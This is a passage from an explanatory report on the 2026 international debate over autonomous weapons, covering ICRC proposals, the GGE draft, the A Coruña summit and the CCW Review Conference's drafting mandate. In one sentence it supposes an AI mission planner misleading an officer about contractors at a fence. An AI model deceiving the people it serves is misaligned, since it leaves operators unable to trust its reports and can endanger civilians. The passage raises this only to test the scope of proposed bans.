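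The ICRC's other proposals rely less on judgments about learned behavior. Its working paper suggests banning weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would cover Buchan's vehicle whatever its error rate, because its designers built it to select people. If an operator had to approve every target, the vehicle would no longer be an autonomous weapon and the ban would not apply. A reviewer could establish most of this from the design, but would still have to check that the vehicle could not fire without approval.

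The ICRC also wants to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its working paper contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries troops for a day and then returns to civilian use. A weapon activated while the bus was a lawful target might strike after the bus had become protected again. Earlier GGE drafts included this limit, but it was gone by July 2026. Even with such a limit, a reviewer would need tests to find out which objects the software identifies as tanks.

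The July draft would, however, have barred the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The ICRC welcomed this prohibition but said it reflected and gave practical form to the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The prohibition is therefore narrower than a new ban on designs that nobody can explain.

Neither version would restrict the mission planner much, since it doesn't select targets or fire weapons. Even if the planner misled an officer about the contractors at the fence, a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would not cover it unless it was part of such a weapon.

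### What governments decided in 2026

Governments discussed military AI at two main meetings in 2026. The first was a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries there signed a declaration of 20 principles. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not China or the United States. The declaration is not binding, but its principles include human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, risk assessments and robust testing, all of which would help reviewers if governments put them into practice. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest document at the previous summit in Seoul in 2024.

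The second meeting was the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened in Geneva on November 16 and was due to end on November 20. Shortly before it began, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Supporters of a treaty wanted the conference to open formal negotiations on a binding protocol.

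The conference did not do so. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so opposition from a few governments, including Russia and the United States, blocked a negotiating mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing IHL already governs these weapons.

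Many governments wanted a binding protocol, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for one. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

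Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts how the text weakened over the week. He favors a treaty, and some of the meetings he describes were closed. Early on, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. By Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", though few seemed to know what that meant. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

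The new mandate goes a little further than the old one. The group's earlier task was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). It now has to draft the instrument itself. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an AI researcher who campaigns for regulation, called the result "an empty agreement".

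The critics have good reason to doubt that the talks will produce a binding ban, since any state can still block one. The mandate also doesn't require the new text to prohibit unpredictable weapons. A reviewer who examines Buchan's vehicle in 2027 will have to judge its predictability under existing law.
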